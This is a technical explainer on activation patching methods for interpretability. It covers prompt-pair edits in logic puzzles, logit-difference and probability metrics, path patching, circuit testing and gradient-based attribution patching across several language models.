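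A third edit targets the truth values. It makes A false and B true, which changes the first letter from A to B. The letters stay in place, so a head cannot score well merely by copying the changed words "true" and "false".

This fact edit needs two changes, making A false and B true. If only A became false, the model proof would list both false facts, starting with A, so its first letter would not change. If only B became true, either letter could correctly begin the proof. Replacing one letter is enough in Nguyen and colleagues' puzzles because those puzzles list only true facts.

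The fourth edit is a rule edit that changes only one word, replacing the operator "or" with "and", or the reverse. When A is true and B is false, the "or" proof begins with A, which is sufficient for C. The "and" proof begins with B, because B being false prevents the rule from establishing C.

The researchers use this edit only when one of the two facts is true and the other is false. Either fact could begin the proof if both were true in an "or" puzzle or both were false in an "and" puzzle. They ran the experiment on Gemma-2-27B because the smaller models' puzzles always used "or".

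All these edits work on letters and on rules that the prompt states. Studies of meaningful sentences may replace whole terms instead, and other studies vary a rule that the prompt doesn't state.

### How prompt order limits what patching can find

Because attention heads cannot use later tokens, all activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs. Patching one of these activations replaces it with the same value, so the measured effect is zero no matter how much the model relies on it.

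Chen and colleagues show this with two prompt orders. When the facts come before the definition of C, changing the value of B can affect what the model computes while processing the definition. In Qwen3-8B, the last token of the definition had the largest patching effect in the middle layers.

When the definition comes first, a later change cannot affect the activations at the definition's tokens, so patching them must have no effect.

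The researchers also used ablation and found an effect of the definition in both orders, so the zero doesn't mean the model ignores it. Ablation replaces the attention and MLP outputs at the definition's tokens with an average over the whole prompt, which doesn't require a difference between two prompts.

The order also affects how well the model solves the task, so choosing the more revealing order isn't a complete solution. Qwen3-8B answered 87.0% of the clean prompts correctly with the facts first, but only 74.2% with the definition first. Putting the definition first lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 61.8% on puzzles about grouping, such as "(A and B) and C", but raised it from 72.8% to 76.8% on puzzles such as "A and (B or C)". Results from one order may therefore not describe how the model solves the same puzzle in the other.

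The question edit in *A Implies B* has a similar limitation. The rules and facts come before the question, so when only the question changes, their activations are identical in both runs and patching them reveals nothing. The researchers conclude that the models reason "lazily", with most of the relevant circuit becoming active after the question. The question edit cannot establish this on its own, because it cannot detect any earlier processing of the rules and facts.

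The researchers acknowledge part of this limit. Their circuit in Mistral-7B starts at layer 9, and they note that lower layers may already have substantially processed the rules and facts. The truth-value edit changes the facts themselves, so it is better suited to testing whether those lower layers process the facts.

Changing only the written premise leaves even fewer tokens to patch. In Nguyen and colleagues' format, the model chooses a rule number only a few tokens of punctuation and fixed wording after the changed letter. The edit can show how the selected letter affects the choice, but all the rules come before that letter, so patching their text would always have zero effect.

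The order of facts and rules matters for the same reason. If "O is true" comes before "If O then P", the model can combine them while reading the rule. If the rule comes first, the rule's tokens cannot carry the information that O is true, so the model has to combine the two later. In Nguyen and colleagues' printed examples, the facts come first in the fact edit and last in the other four edits.

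Early edits have the opposite drawback. Changing Rule 2 can alter the activations at every later rule, the question and each written step. Patching a token in any of these places may restore the answer because the model passes information through that position, even if the token is unrelated to Rule 2.

### Comparison of the edits

| Edit | What stays fixed | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show |
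|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a fact (O becomes K) | Rules and question | The component carries information about which letter is a known fact | Whether the model matched the letter to a rule or only copied it |
| Change what a rule requires (B alone becomes B with R) | Facts, earlier steps and first premise | The component carries information about whether one premise is enough | Which of the two edited rules mattered, if both are patched together |
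| Move a rule (from Rule 3 to Rule 2) | Facts, premise and conclusion | The component depends on which rule matches the premise | Whether it encodes the rule's number or its place in the list |
| Change the written premise (I becomes V) | Facts, rules and question | The component carries information about the selected premise that affects the rule choice | Where the model first reads and stores the rules |
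| Reorder steps in the solved examples | The whole final puzzle and its earlier steps | The component responds to the search order in the examples | Whether the model applies facts and rules correctly |
| Change the question (C becomes E) | Facts and rules | The component depends on what the question asks | Which reasoning step it serves, or what the model did before the question |
| Swap the rules' positions and patch only the keys | Facts, question and correct answer | The head uses these keys to locate the relevant rule | How the model applies the rule after finding it |
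| Exchange the truth values of A and B | Rules, letters and question | The component depends on which fact is true | How the model processed the rules before it read the facts |
| Exchange "or" and "and" | Facts, letters and question | The component depends on the operator | How the model handles two true or two false facts |

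## How do logit differences measure a component's contribution?

Each edited prompt pair gives two tokens to compare, such as the rule numbers 3 and 2 when a rule moves up one line. The logit difference is the clean token's logit minus the corrupted token's, and its change under a patch measures how much the patch shifts the model's preference between them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this measure, scaled by the gap between the two unpatched runs, as standard practice.

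### Sufficiency and necessity scores

The researcher subtracts the same two logits in the same order in every run. Suppose the model gives the token "3" a logit of 12 and the token "2" a logit of 7 on the clean prompt, so the logit difference is 5. On the corrupted prompt the logits are 8 and 11, so the difference is −3, which is negative because "2" now has the higher logit. The gap between the two runs is 8.

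Denoising one head, by copying its clean output into the corrupted run, raises the difference from −3 to −1.4. The sufficiency score, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, is the share of the gap that this patch restores:

`sufficiency = (denoised − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−1.4 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.2`

Noising the same head, by copying its corrupted output into the clean run, lowers the difference from 5 to 2.6. The necessity score has the same form:

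`necessity = (noised − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.6 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.7`

A low necessity score marks an important component, despite the name. The necessity score of 0.7 is the share of the gap that remains after the patch, so the patch removed the other 0.3. A head that makes no difference has a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1, and these values are reversed for a head that carries the whole effect. The share restored (0.2) and the share removed (0.3) need not match, because heads can depend on one another or stand in for one another.

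Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. If denoising a head lowers the difference from −3 to −3.8, its sufficiency is −0.1, so its clean output pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Such heads make a high score for a group of heads harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a group containing only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may seem to restore the model's performance completely.

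### Why researchers subtract one logit from another

The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. If the logit of "3" minus the logit of "2" is 5, then "3" is about 148 times as probable as "2". If the difference is −3, "2" is about 20 times as probable as "3". A single logit means little by itself, since adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same.

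Subtraction also cancels anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. In the task with Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda consider a head that raises the logits of all names. The model may need such a head to produce a name at all, but the head doesn't favor either one. Similarly, a head that raises the logits of all numbers equally after the word "Rule" has no effect on the logit difference between "3" and "2".

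Logit differences also suit transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream and, apart from a rescaling step before the final output, that addition changes the logit difference by a fixed amount. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the difference in favour of the other name, however large the difference already is, but the effect on that name's probability depends on what all the other components do.

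### Averaging over many pairs

Dividing by the gap makes pairs comparable, but a small gap can inflate a pair's score and distort the average. Suppose nine pairs like the one above each have a gap of 8 and a shift of 1.6 after denoising, for a sufficiency of 0.2. In a tenth pair, the edit hardly affects the model, and the logit difference is 2.1 on the clean prompt and 2.0 on the corrupted one. Because the gap is only 0.1, a patch that shifts the difference by 0.4 has a sufficiency of 4. This pair raises the average over all ten to 0.58, nearly three times the score of each of the other nine.

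Nguyen and colleagues compute a sufficiency score for each pair and rank the heads by the average score, which they call the average indirect effect. Every pair has equal weight, so a few pairs with tiny gaps can dominate the average. Their minimum gap of 0.5 removes the worst cases, although a shift of 0.4 in a pair with that gap would still score 0.8. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also filters out pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one of its tasks.

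*A Implies B* instead averages the logit differences first and then divides. In the example with ten pairs, the shifts add up to 14.8 and the gaps to 72.1, which gives 0.21. The tenth pair now hardly affects the result. However, pairs with large gaps count for more, so the result mostly describes the puzzles where the edit strongly changes the model's preference. The average gap can also come close to zero if some pairs have negative gaps. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which also divides averages, reports that the denominator stayed positive in every random resample of its prompts.

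*A Implies B* also uses a score that runs in the opposite direction from the necessity score, so a high score marks an important head. The researchers copy activations from the altered prompt into the original run and subtract the original answer's logit from the altered answer's. The score is 0 if the model's preference does not change and 1 if it moves all the way to the altered answer. The head with a necessity of 0.7 would therefore score 0.3.

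Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the order of averaging matters on real data. They used the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the task with Mary and John, and measured its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average and got 87%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure, with a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent.

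Removing those few prompts would not solve the problem, because scores on the ordinary prompts also varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and neither kind of average shows this. A confidence interval around the average doesn't show it either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) resamples its 160 prompt pairs 10,000 times and counts an effect only if the 95% interval excludes zero. That interval measures the uncertainty in the average, so the spread across pairs has to be reported separately.

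### Probability, log probability and accuracy

The worked example looks quite different under other measures. The table assumes that the two candidate tokens share practically all of the probability.

| Measure | Corrupted run | After denoising | Clean run | After noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3 | −1.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Probability of the clean answer | 4.7% | 19.8% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
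| Log probability of the clean answer | −3.05 | −1.62 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Probability difference | −0.91 | −0.60 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Does the model choose the clean answer? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Noising changes the logits more than denoising does (2.4 against 1.6), but denoising changes the probability more (about 15 percentage points against 6). This happens because the softmax function compresses differences when a probability is close to 0 or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

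Measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the task with Mary and John. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name with the other one, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. A head had to lower it by about 2.7 points to count as detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, so they missed it when they measured probability, but they detected both heads when they measured logit difference.

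Replacing all the names with unrelated ones then cut the probability of the original answer to 0.05%. Measuring probability now missed both heads, but measuring logit difference could still detect them.

The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs at each token of a subject's name, again using replacement prompts. The total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead of replacement, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used noise and probability when they reported that the last token was important, so that result depends partly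 on how they measured it.

Log probability avoids the compression near zero but not the compression near 100%. In the table, noising lowers it by less than 0.07 even though the odds in favour of the clean answer fall from about 148:1 to 13:1. Log probability also doesn't distinguish a patch that raises only the clean answer from one that raises both candidates at the expense of other tokens. Subtracting one candidate's log probability from the other's removes both problems, because the result equals the logit difference. Log probabilities are more practical when answers have several tokens, because a researcher can add them up over the whole answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares complete answers this way.

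Neither patch in the table changes the model's choice, so neither affects accuracy. When many heads each contribute a little, measuring only accuracy may make it seem that none of them matters, or that only the one that happens to change the answer does. Chen and colleagues report both accuracy and a continuous measure, and their results show a similar problem with larger interventions. With the facts first in the prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 41.2% after they ablated 32 heads of one type and the same after they ablated 64, although the model's support for the right answer had fallen further.

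Chen and colleagues measure that support with the probability difference, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the opposite one. They report the shift in this value, after an intervention minus before, without dividing it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this measure is easier to compare across prompts than a logit difference because it always lies between −1 and 1, and that it can include the summed probabilities of several acceptable answers.

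Without a denominator, no single pair can produce an enormous score. But the probability difference is compressed near its extremes, just as probability is. When the two answers share all the probability, as in the table, the difference equals twice the probability of the correct answer, minus 1. If the wrong answer already has almost all the probability, a component that pushes the model further toward it can hardly change the difference. A shift of 0.3 is therefore not comparable with a sufficiency of 0.3.

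Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where they disagree. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another option, compares the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with those in the clean run. It detects changes that comparing two tokens would miss, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

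### What the logit difference can hide

A patch can raise the logit difference without raising the right answer's logit. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so anything that damages the model's computation tends to lower that logit. Suppose a patch changes the right answer's logit from 8 to 5 and the wrong answer's from 11 to 5. The difference rises from −3 to 0, which gives a sufficiency of 0.375. That is higher than the useful head's 0.2, even though the right answer's logit has fallen.

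The probability difference has the same weakness. If a patch makes the model write an unrelated word, both answers' probabilities fall towards zero, and a difference of −0.91 rises towards 0. Chen and colleagues keep only pairs that the model answers correctly on both prompts, so the difference starts below zero in every corrupted run. This kind of damage therefore always looks like recovery, although it cannot by itself raise the difference above zero.

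Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does this by reporting each answer's log probability alongside the logit difference. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) notes that, on multiple-choice questions, some components support the correct option by lowering the others, so a fall in the wrong answer's logit is not always a sign of damage. It compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options.

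Patching may also move the model to a third answer that is correct for neither prompt. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The clean prompt contained 60 and 10, and the corrupted one 3 and 10. When they patched activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, the answer changed from 10 to 3 rather than to 60. The patched activations carried the position of the larger number in the clean prompt, which was first, so the model gave the first number in the corrupted prompt.

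The researchers compared the logits of 3 and 10 because the difference between 60 and 10 would not have shown what happened. This choice also protects against copying, because a patch that merely copied the clean number into the corrupted run could raise the logit of 60 but not that of 3. The fact edit that exchanges O and K lacks this protection.

Third answers can also arise in the letter puzzles, such as the one where the premise V satisfies both Rule 8 and Rule 11. One remedy is to include more alternatives in the comparison. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies ten levels of confidence, such as "highly likely", and subtracts the average logit of the other nine from the logit of the original one. But an average can understate a change in one alternative. If a single alternative gains 9 logits, the average rises by only 1, even though the model may now choose that alternative.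 The puzzle with two valid rules would be better served by adding up the probabilities of all valid answers, as *Beyond Patching* does for sets of numbers.

Finally, a score doesn't show whether the output changed. In the worked example, a patch has to restore more than 0.375 of the gap before 3 has a higher logit than 2. In another pair, with logit differences of 5 and 1, the clean answer has the higher logit on both prompts. Denoising can then achieve a sufficiency of 1 without changing the answer.

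### Does the answer flip to the predicted alternative?

A stricter test is to predict a specific new answer before patching and count only the runs in which the model gives it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) call this flip-to-target in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. Their puzzles list facts that link made-up names, and the model follows a chain of links, writing down each name it reaches. The researchers change one fact so that a step leads to a different name. They then copy the activations at that name into the clean run, at the position of the original name.

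The other facts determine where the new name leads, so the researchers can work out the expected final answer in advance. They distinguish three outcomes:

- the model gives the expected answer, which counts as a flip to the target;
- it gives some other new answer, which counts only as disruption;
- it keeps the original answer.

Flip-to-target separates a patch that carries usable content from one that only disrupts the computation. A disrupted model may change its answer, but it is unlikely to produce the predicted one by chance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* instead measures how often the first token changes, so any new answer counts. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* uses a measure closer to flip-to-target. It checks whether the correct option has the highest logit of the four, though a token outside those options could still have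 a higher one.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane add several controls. They patch the same activations at a random position to see how often flips occur anyway. They also patch them after the model has written its answer, when no flip should be possible. In another control, they copy in a name from an unrelated puzzle, which should rarely appear as the answer. Finally, they patch the changed fact in the prompt itself to estimate the most flips the method can achieve.

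Hindupur and colleagues use a similar test, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of patched runs in which the predicted token has the highest logit in the vocabulary. In their puzzle, the right prediction depends on what the researcher thinks the activation carries. The answer should become 60 if it carries the value of the larger number and 3 if it carries the position. A well-chosen prompt pair can therefore distinguish two explanations even when the answer should change under both.

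In the letter puzzles, copying the activations for "V" into a run with the premise "I" should change the rule number from 4 to 8. An answer of 11 would count as disruption, even though the model had applied a valid rule to "V". Flip-to-target works best when the altered prompt has only one correct answer, or when the researcher accepts every valid answer.

The flip-to-target test is also less sensitive than a logit difference. The head with a sufficiency of 0.2 would fail it, and so might every other head in a circuit when patched alone. Logit differences are therefore better for searching through hundreds of heads for partial contributions, while flip-to-target is better for larger patches that the researcher expects to change the answer, such as a whole group of heads or the residual stream at a token.

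## Which part of the model is patched, and at which token?

A sufficiency or necessity score describes one component at one token position, or at a few positions patched together, so the same prompt pair can be used to test different things. For example, in one pair, "If L then N" moves from Rule 3 to Rule 2. If patching a head's output at the text of the rules restores the answer 3, the output there carries information about the rule that later parts of the model use. If patching it just before the rule number restores the answer, the head helps the model choose between 3 and 2.

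Nguyen and colleagues test every head at both sites. They call a head a reading head if patching it matters at the causal span, and a decision head if patching it matters at the decision position. These names describe where a head acts, which may differ from what it does. An attention head writes its output at the token that receives the information, so a head that only brings a letter from Rule 3 to the decision position counts as a decision head. *A Implies B* uses "decision head" more narrowly, for one of three groups of heads that act at the last token before the answer.

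Information can also pass through a token between the two sites. *A Implies B* notes that models tend to store information about a sentence at its full stop. The full stop is the same in both prompts, so it lies outside the causal span, and a study that patches only the two sites can miss the heads that write to it.

Patching the causal span still requires choosing which altered text to include. When a rule's condition changes, Nguyen and colleagues patch both altered rules together. When a rule moves, they patch only the text of the rule used in the clean solution. This may lower the scores of the reading heads because the other altered rule stays corrupted.

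### From the whole residual stream to a single query

A researcher also has to choose how much to replace at the token. Smaller patches give more specific answers but require more runs, as the counts for GPT-2 small show.

| What is replaced | Patches per token | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | 12 | The information has reached this token by that layer |
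| MLP output | 12 | The MLP adds something that depends on the information |
| Attention head's output | 144 | The head brings the information to this token |
| Head's query | 144 | The information affects where the head attends from this token |
| Head's key | 144 | The information affects how strongly the head attends to this token |
| Head's value | 144 | The information is part of what the head copies from this token |

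Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to finer patches once the rough location is clear. A residual stream patch replaces everything earlier layers wrote at the token, so it cannot show which layer supplied the information.

In *A Implies B*, patching MLP outputs after changing the question mostly gave scores below 0.1. The exception was the first layer's MLP, which the researchers regard as part of how the model represents each token. They therefore concentrated on attention heads. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result to justify patching only heads, so their experiments don't test what the MLPs contribute when the model writes out its steps.

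Patching a head's query, key and value separately shows whether the head matters because of where it attends or what it copies. *A Implies B* found that, in Gemma-2-9B, changing the question affected head 11 in layer 19 mainly through its query, so the question influences where this head attends. Only the value mattered for head 6 in layer 23, which attends to much the same place whatever the question is and copies information from there. Patching each head's whole output would show only that both heads are important.

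### Does a head find a rule by its content?

When the question is about C, a head that attends to the rule about C might be matching the letter, or it might be attending to a fixed place in the list that happens to hold the right rule. To distinguish these possibilities, *A Implies B* copies only the rules' keys from the prompt in which the two rules are swapped.

This patch makes a head that finds rules by matching letters attend to the wrong rule. A head that always attends to the first rule still does so and copies the same information, because the patch leaves the values unchanged. A fall in performance is therefore evidence that some heads find the rule by its content.

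In Gemma-2-9B, four keys had strong effects. Three of them serve heads that the researchers, by changing the question, had already identified as rule-locating. The fourth serves a head in layer 17 that was not on that list, and one head on the list, in layer 21, is not served by any of the four keys. The results of the two experiments largely overlap, but neither experiment gives a complete list.

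A key patch cannot always isolate one head, because heads share keys and values in pairs in Gemma-2-9B and in groups of four in Mistral-7B. Heads in a group may also do similar work, so the unpatched heads can outweigh a patch to one of them. When the researchers patched whole groups in Mistral-7B, a group in layer 9 stood out, although its heads had shown only weak effects when patched individually.

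### Path patching

Patching a head's output normally affects every later component that uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that this kind of patching cannot distinguish. In one, head A affects the model's output only through head B. In the other, A affects the model's output directly, and B takes A's result as input and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching distinguishes them by changing only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver.

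Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the task with Mary and John. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the query, key or value that the receiver would now have.
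4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query, key or value. Let everything after it run as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from the sender through a third head to the receiver. The remaining route is direct in that no other head carries the information, although an MLP may still transform it.

The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case patching measures a head's direct effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues started with this receiver and found the heads that copy the correct name. They then used those heads' queries as the receiver, found four heads that influence them, and continued backwards through the model.

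Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler version that freezes no components. They run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, save the receiver's altered output, and copy only that output into a second clean run. The score for the sender-receiver pair is 1 minus the necessity score of this second patch, averaged over prompt pairs.

Suppose the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt, and 3.4 in the last run. The necessity score is (3.4 + 3) / 8 = 0.8, so the path score is 0.2, which means that corrupting the sender removed a fifth of the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences through this receiver.

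This total-effect score shows that the receiver depends on the sender, but not whether it does so directly. If A feeds B and B feeds C, the score can link A to C even though C never receives A's output directly. Wang and colleagues' version would hold B fixed, so it would not link A to C. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues say that the edges in their circuit diagrams should be read as dependencies.

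They also point out that the score favours receivers with a strong effect on the output. If fully corrupting a receiver removes 0.3 of the gap, and a third of that effect comes from the sender, the path score is about 0.1. A weaker receiver whose corruption removes only 0.05 scores at most about 0.05, even if it depends entirely on the sender. A diagram of the strongest edges would include the first pair and could omit the second.

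### Testing a set of heads together

High scores suggest which heads are responsible for the model's behavior, and researchers test this hypothesis by intervening on all of those heads at once. Nguyen and colleagues take the 30 top-ranked heads for each role in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 3% of the total, and patch them together in both directions. They use new prompt pairs, so a head that ranked highly by chance on the first set gains no advantage.

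*A Implies B* lets only the proposed circuit run normally on the original prompt and freezes every other head at its output from the prompt with the other question. This tests the whole route more strictly than a denoising patch does. A denoising patch copies activations from a complete clean run, so a late head's output already reflects the earlier heads that fed it. Patching a set of late heads can therefore restore the answer even if the set includes none of the heads they depend on. When every head outside the circuit is frozen, the circuit's own heads have to pass the information along.

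The researchers divide the resulting logit difference by that of the unpatched model. With every head frozen, the ratio in Gemma-2-9B is −1.0, which means the model prefers the other question's answer just as strongly. With the 13 heads of the circuit running normally, it is 0.94. Removing one of the four groups of heads from the circuit gives these results:

| Heads running normally | Ratio to the full model |
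|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| Without the heads that locate the rule | −0.97 |
| Without the heads that move the rule's information | −0.40 |
| Without the heads that process the facts | 0.17 |
| Without the heads that select the answer | −1.11 |

This scale starts at −1, so the figures are not sufficiency scores. Without its fact-processing heads, the circuit has a ratio of 0.17, which is 59% of the way from −1 to 1, so it still closes more than half of the gap. The researchers, however, describe the effect that remains after removing any group as almost trivial.

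The 13 heads are also sufficient only when the rest of the model has already processed the prompt. The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so freezing the other heads preserves what they computed from the rules and facts. The researchers acknowledge that replacing the lower layers' activations with zeros or averages could break the circuit completely.

A circuit can match the full model's performance without including everything the model uses, because if two routes can each produce the answer, either is enough alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check that performance falls equally in both. The two differed little when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between them, nearly as large as the full model's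 average logit difference of 3.56.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct name. Its average logit difference was closer to the full model's, within 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But it was less complete, because it diverged much more from the model when they removed random sets of heads.

### Why the scores of single heads don't add up

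In the Gemma-2-9B test, the drops from removing each of the four groups add up to 6.07, but the difference between the full circuit and the empty one is only 1.94. The sum is larger because it counts the same loss several times. The groups work largely in sequence, so removing any one can undo much of what the others achieve.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain the problem. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the answer. In the second, either A or B is enough, so denoising either one restores the answer and noising only one does nothing. The sufficiency scores of A and B therefore add up to 0 in the first circuit and 2 in the second, although the correct total is 1 in both.

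Nguyen and colleagues rank heads by sufficiency and test only the top 30, so two heads that work only in combination may both rank too low to be tested. Ranking by necessity as well would help find them, but ranking by necessity alone would miss heads that can replace each other.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, position and prompt pair. Testing 1,024 heads at two positions on 200 pairs takes 409,600 patched runs, and testing individual neurons or pairs of heads takes far more. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced an approximation that estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient lists how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number of an activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole patch:

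`estimated effect = gradient · δ`

Here δ is the new activation minus the old one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a head's output has two entries, the patch would change them by 1 and 3, and their gradients are 0.4 and 0.3. The estimated change in the logit difference is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.3. If an exact patch changes the logit difference by 1.6, the estimate is 0.3 too low.

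The calculation needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the calculation to the connections between components and used it to discard the least important connections.

The gradient estimate fails when the output does not change linearly with the patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. The first occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A tiny change to its query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the whole query could move the attention to another token. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights for query and key patches. The second failure occurs when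 positive and negative effects cancel in the gradient.

The first failure is a particular risk in rule puzzles. In Mistral-7B, *A Implies B* found a rule-locating head that, on average, gives 93% of its attention within the puzzle to the conclusion of the correct rule. Gradients could badly underestimate what this head's query contributes.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature of the component itself made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their second-order correction instead measures how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch, taking the rest of the network into account:

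`corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ`

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the activation changes. The method doesn't need to build this table, because a second backward pass gives the product of H and δ. If the added term is 0.25 in the example, the estimate rises from 1.3 to 1.55. For large patches, the correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the patch into smaller steps and recalculates both terms at each step.

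Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest true effects. The errors below are percentages of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
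| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for names in two of the models but barely helps with facts, where the researchers replaced a word with a random token. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. The researchers measured the log probability of the right answer, which flattens as the probability nears 100% and may add some curvature that a logit difference would avoid. None of the tasks involves applying a stated rule.

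A large ratio of the second-order term to the first estimate suggests that the estimate may be inaccurate. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 / 1.3 = 0.19. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

Another approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to adjust the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, so shifting all the unmeasured estimates by the median error helps. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. They caution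 that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the model's behaviour, so the selected heads need to be tested together with exact patches.

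## Where are facts and rules applied when the model answers at once?

Two studies have traced how language models solve short logic puzzles without first writing out any reasoning. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Implies B*, follows a small set of attention heads from the question to the answer. Chen and colleagues map how the importance of the facts, the logical expression and the question changes from layer to layer. Their first version, published in January 2026, covered two Qwen3 models, and they later added Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

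### From the question to the first letter of the proof

With the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the model must choose between A and B as the first letter of its proof when asked about C, but can only start with D when asked about E. On 400 puzzles, Mistral-7B solved 96% of those about the simple rule but only 70% of those about the "or" rule. A model that always found the right rule and then picked A or B at random would solve 100% of the simple-rule puzzles and 50% of the "or" puzzles, so Mistral's errors probably come mostly from misusing the facts. Gemma-2-9B solved more than 83% overall. For Gemma-2-27B, the paper reports both 86% and "nearly perfect", which don't agree.

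The researchers first changed the question from C to E and patched whole layers. In Mistral, the patch's effect changed sharply between layers 12 and 13 (counting from 0), which suggests that information about the question moves to another token there. They then patched single heads and found about a dozen that mattered, in four groups.

The first group of heads locates the rule, acting at the letter in the question. The clearest example is head 9 in layer 12, which gives nearly all its attention to the conclusion of the right rule. Four weaker heads in layers 9 and 14 attend mostly to that conclusion or to the full stop after it. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules and patched only the keys, the three keys with the largest effects were those used by these five heads. Another key, in layer 15, is used by heads that also locate the rule, though less precisely. The researchers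 had not found these heads by editing the question.

The second group moves the result to the colon after "Answer", the last token before the proof. Head 11 in layer 13 gives 54% of its attention to the question's letter, about ten times as much as to any other token in the puzzle. It attends to the same place each time and copies whatever the earlier heads have written there, so only its value depends on the question.

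Two heads in layer 16 process the facts. They give 56% and 70% of their attention to the list of facts, and usually less to a false fact than to a true one. On many puzzles they attend more to the fact that the proof needs, but not consistently. The decision heads, in layers 17 and 19, are more precise. On the puzzles that Mistral solves, the two largest attention weights of head 8 in layer 19 always fall on the correct letter, once in the rule and once in the facts.

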